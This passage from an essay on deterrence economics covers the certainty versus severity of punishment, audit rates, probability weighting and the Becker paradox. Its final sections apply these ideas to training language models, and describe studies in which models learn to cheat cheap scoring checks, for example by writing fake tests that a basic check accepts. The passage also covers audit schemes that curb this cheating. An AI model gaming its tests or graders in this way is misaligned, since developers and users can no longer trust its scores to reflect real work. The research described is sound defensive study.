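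Hawaii tried the opposite approach of certain but mild punishment. Under its HOPE programme, judges ordered frequent random drug tests for people on probation and jailed them for a few days after each violation. In a randomized trial with 493 people, Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman (2009) found that police arrested 21% of those in the programme for new crimes within a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. But in a larger trial with about 1,500 people at four sites in other states, Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016) found that the programme did not reduce arrests overall. Certain but mild punishment is evidently not enough by itself, and its effect may depend on the judge or on how well officials run the scheme.

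Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime better than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening already long sentences deters very little. Another review, Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less that it responds to harsher sanctions.

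Much of the evidence that certainty deters comes from putting more police on the streets. Nagin distinguishes two ways in which police deter. An officer standing outside a shop makes robbing it unattractive, while a detective raises the chance of an arrest afterwards. Nagin considers the evidence for the first effect stronger. A random audit is more like the detective, since the auditor arrives after the supplier has decided whether to test the batch. The research on police patrols is therefore weaker support for frequent audits than it first appears.

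Larger fines might deter cheating even though longer prison sentences have weak effects, because a supplier has to pay the whole fine at once.

### What people know about audit rates

A change in p cannot deter people who do not notice it. Gary Kleck and colleagues (2005), in *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, asked 1,500 residents of large American counties how likely and how severe they thought punishment was for various crimes. Their answers had almost no relation to the actual likelihood and severity of punishment in their counties.

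Firms that deal with auditors regularly can be just as badly informed. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Marcelo Bérgolo and colleagues had Uruguay's tax authority send letters to more than 20,000 firms. Firms whose letter gave no figures guessed, on average, that they had a roughly 40% chance of being audited over three years, when the true chance was about 12%.

Other letters gave an audit rate and a penalty rate taken from random samples of similar firms, so the figures varied by chance. Firms that received these letters paid about 6% more value-added tax than the others. But firms whose letters gave a higher audit rate or penalty paid no more than those whose letters gave lower ones. Many firms learned that audits were rarer than they had thought and still paid more. This result contradicts both the prediction that people respond to pF and the view that they respond mainly to p.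 The entire increase seems to have come from reminding firms that audits exist.

A review of criminal decision-making by Pogarsky cites studies in which offenders revised their estimate of the risk after committing crimes and after being punished. News of other people's penalties can have a similar effect. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine on an American paper mill for water pollution cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the reduction came from other mills, which had apparently learned that the regulator was serious. A buyer with many suppliers could deter more cheating with each penalty by telling the other suppliers about it.

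It is less clear whether the buyer should publish its audit rate. In experiments reported in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (Baker, Harel and Kugler), people were deterred more when they did not know the exact sanction or chance of detection. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) found a case in which secrecy backfired. Participants privately saw a random number and earned more for reporting a higher one. A person or a machine then checked reports under rules that the researchers had either explained or left unclear.

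Participants exaggerated about as much to the machine as to the person when the rules were clear, but more to the machine when the rules were unclear. They also exaggerated more to the machine when they didn't know how it worked than when they did. They tended either to be completely honest or to claim the maximum. A buyer who checks reports with software may therefore do better to explain the procedure, while still choosing batches at random.

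### The Becker paradox

People still take small risks of terrible outcomes, even though in theory a state that could inflict unlimited punishment should be able to stop crime with almost no police. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2010) call this conflict between the theory and the evidence the Becker paradox.

The death penalty in the United States is the closest legal example of a rare and extreme punishment. In 2012, a National Research Council committee concluded that existing studies could not show whether it raised, lowered or had no effect on homicide rates.

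In *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011) list the usual explanations, which include a taste for risk, limited wealth, mistaken convictions and bribery. Mistaken convictions and bribery are reasons for a society not to impose extreme penalties, but they do not explain why someone who faces a small chance of disaster would take it.

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, use the example of drivers who run red lights to set the usual explanations aside. The driver gains at most about a minute and risks injury or death. No court has to impose this penalty, and the driver can't escape it through bribery or bankruptcy. The paper cites Bar-Ilan's calculation, from Israeli data, of how bad each kind of accident would have to be to deter a risk-neutral driver. The last column of the table follows from the condition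 F ≥ g/p, with a gain of one minute.

| Accident | Loss that would be enough to deter | Implied chance per red light |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury | 0.9 days | 1 in 1,300 |
| Serious injury | 13.9 days | 1 in 20,000 |
| Death | 69.4 days | 1 in 100,000 |

Red-light running causes about 260,000 accidents a year in the United States, even though the risk of death alone should deter drivers. Almost everyone would rather lose 70 days than die. Drivers who use mobile phones take a similar risk, as did Americans who drove without seat belts before the law required them. Only 10 to 20% of motorists wore seat belts voluntarily before 1985.

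Research on insurance comes closer to a controlled test. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues (1978) asked people whether they would insure against various losses. The less likely the loss, the larger they made it, so that the expected loss stayed the same. A principal does the same when replacing frequent audits with rare ones that carry severe penalties. Risk-averse people should buy fairly priced insurance in every case, but below a certain probability, the number who said they would fell sharply.

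### How people weigh small probabilities

Psychologists have found that people do not weigh probabilities as evenly as expected utility theory assumes. Someone forced to play Russian roulette would pay more to remove the last bullet than to go from four bullets to three, although each step lowers the risk by one in six. Economists describe such attitudes with a weighting function w(p), which turns a probability into the weight a person gives it. A common choice is Prelec's function,

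w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α),

where α is between 0 and 1 and β is positive. It overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones.

One might expect this to explain the paradox, but it makes the paradox worse, because people who overweight a small chance of punishment should be easier to deter. Dhami and al-Nowaihi prove that Becker's result survives under two leading alternatives to expected utility, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory. In the first, a cheat gives the penalty a weight of 1 − w(1 − p). If money has constant utility, the penalty then has to be at least

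F ≥ g/(1 − w(1 − p)).

The table applies this to the supplier who saves 1,000, with α = 0.5 and β = 1 as illustrative values.

| Audit rate | Weight given to the penalty | Penalty needed without weighting | Penalty needed with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 10,000 | 3,600 |
| 5% | 20% | 20,000 | 4,900 |
| 1% | 9.5% | 100,000 | 10,500 |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 1,000,000 | 32,100 |

Rare audits would very easily deter a supplier of this kind. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami therefore add a second tendency, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had noticed when they introduced prospect theory in 1979. People overweight some small probabilities but may ignore extremely small ones. The combined theory gives almost no weight to outcomes whose probability is below some threshold.

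Such a threshold would set a minimum audit rate that does not depend on the supplier's wealth. If a supplier ignores any chance below 0.5%, an audit rate of 0.4% will not deter it however large the penalty, but a rate of 1% might deter it with a fairly small one. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami also mention evidence that some people attend mainly to the probability and dismiss unlikely losses, while others attend mainly to how bad the loss would be. The same threat may therefore deter some suppliers and not others.

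The account has weaknesses. A driver who looks both ways before running a red light may believe, perhaps correctly, that the risk is below average. Many people are also overconfident about their driving, so they may misjudge the risk rather than ignore it. Israeli drivers also responded to higher fines, which they would not have done if they ignored every unlikely consequence of running a light.

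No one knows where the threshold lies for a firm deciding whether to skip a test. The two laboratory experiments with 1% audit rates suggest only that the threat of a penalty may have some effect and that the penalty's size may not matter much.

The buyer can make a small probability harder to dismiss by describing it over a longer period. Paul Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people became more willing to wear seat belts when they heard the risk of an accident over a lifetime of driving rather than on a single trip. At a 1% audit rate, a supplier that skips the test on all of the hundred batches it ships in a year has a 63% chance of being caught at least once, and the buyer can state this figure in the contract.

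### Training language models with audits

Developers train language models by having them write many answers, scoring each one and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring program is often a check that takes few resources to run but that a model can learn to fool. A more accurate check may take too many resources to run on every answer, so the developer, like the buyer of parts, has to decide which answers to audit and how heavily to penalize cheating.

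Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared frequent mild audits with rare severe ones. They trained a small model to score well with a low-compute scoring model and used two larger models as the accurate check. An audited answer received the accurate score, minus a fine if the low-compute score exceeded it by more than a set margin. The fine grew with the excess. They kept the audit rate times the fine rate equal to 1. Other models then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than its answers from before this training.

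| Share of answers audited | Fine rate | Answers judged better |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

The rare, severe audits barely improved the answers, but they roughly halved the share of the proxy score's increase that reflected no real improvement, from 41% to 20%. Most of the gain in quality came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%. Raising it from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits but improved quality by only 0.6 points, so the experiment gives a stronger reason to avoid very rare audits than to use very frequent ones.

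Unlike audits of suppliers, each audit also replaced a misleading score with an accurate one, so more audits taught the model more about good answers even without fines. Wang and colleagues checked this effect by auditing 5% of answers without fines, which raised the result only to 68.0%. Fines therefore explain most of the improvement at that rate. The researchers did not repeat the check at 20%, where the accurate scores would have mattered more.

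In the second experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues (*Audit Where Hacks Pay*, 2026) varied which answers they audited and what score they gave a cheat. One model solved programming problems and had learned to supply its own fake test, which the basic check accepted. At the start, it cheated this way in about a quarter of its answers. The model wrote sixteen answers to each problem, and training favored those that scored above the average of the sixteen.

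Training reinforces a successful cheat most when the other answers in its group fail. If it is the only one of sixteen answers to pass, training pushes the model towards it with a strength of 3.75, compared with 0.56 if twelve pass. Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest passing answers first, and cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps. When they chose groups at random, with the same penalty and budget rule, between 36% and 52% of answers were still cheats at the end. The targeted audits also used about half as many accurate checks, because the budget shrank as cheating disappeared.

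Wang and colleagues found random audits about as efficient as targeted ones, but their targeted audits checked answers on which two cheap scoring models disagreed. Li and colleagues targeted the answers that training was about to reinforce most. This is similar to the tax office's reason for auditing reports of low income, which is to check the most profitable lies.

The size of the penalty mattered up to a point. A passing answer scored 3.5 and an honest failure 0.5. If Li and colleagues also gave a caught cheat 0.5, all sixteen answers in a group of only caught cheats and honest failures scored the same, and the model learned nothing from that group. If they gave a caught cheat −2.5, training pushed the model away from cheating as strongly as it had been pushing the model towards it.

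Beyond a certain point, a larger penalty may add nothing. The training method divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. A very large penalty also increases the spread, so the push against a single caught answer in a group of sixteen can never exceed 3.75. The other fifteen answers, including any undetected cheats, each get a small push in their favor. This limit caps the effective penalty, just as a supplier's limited wealth does.

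Li and colleagues also tested a version of the rule that a penalty should rise as detection becomes less likely. In a number puzzle, they audited a random 28% of passing answers and lowered the score for a caught cheat from −0.8 to −5.94, so that cheating earned the same average score as it would if every answer were audited. Cheating fell, but the trained models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with targeted audits. Auditing every answer did about as well as the targeted audits, so the larger penalty did not make up for auditing fewer answers.

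### Reading a rule and learning from penalties

A supplier whose contract says that one in every fifty untested batches will bring a penalty of 50,000 can work out before any audit that cheating does not pay. The boiling-in-oil contract depends on this reasoning, because its penalty works best when it never has to be imposed. The models in these two experiments were given no contract to read. Audits affected them only by changing the scores of answers they had already written, so a penalty that was never imposed could not influence what they learned.

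Rare audits leave most of the training untouched. The model in the experiment by Wang and colleagues wrote eight answers to each question and learned by comparing them. At a 2% audit rate, 85% of these groups contained no audited answer, and training on them rewarded cheating exactly as if audits did not exist. At a 20% audit rate, only 17% of groups contained no audited answer. When a fine of 50 was imposed, it was so large that a few answers dominated the adjustment to the model. A model that changes a little after every step is affected by how much the penalty varies as well as by its average, whereas a risk-neutral person cares only about the average.

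People who learn from experience can behave in a similar way. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig et al., 2004) compared people who read a description of a gamble with people who had to discover its odds by drawing samples. Those who read the description chose as if they overweighted rare outcomes, while those who drew samples chose as if they underweighted them, partly because they drew few samples and often never saw the rare outcome.

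The supplier's manager who signed the contract may judge the threat like someone who has read a description of it, but the technicians who run the tests know only what has happened in the workshop. At an audit rate of 5%, there is a 46% chance that a technician who has skipped the test on fifteen batches has never seen an audit.
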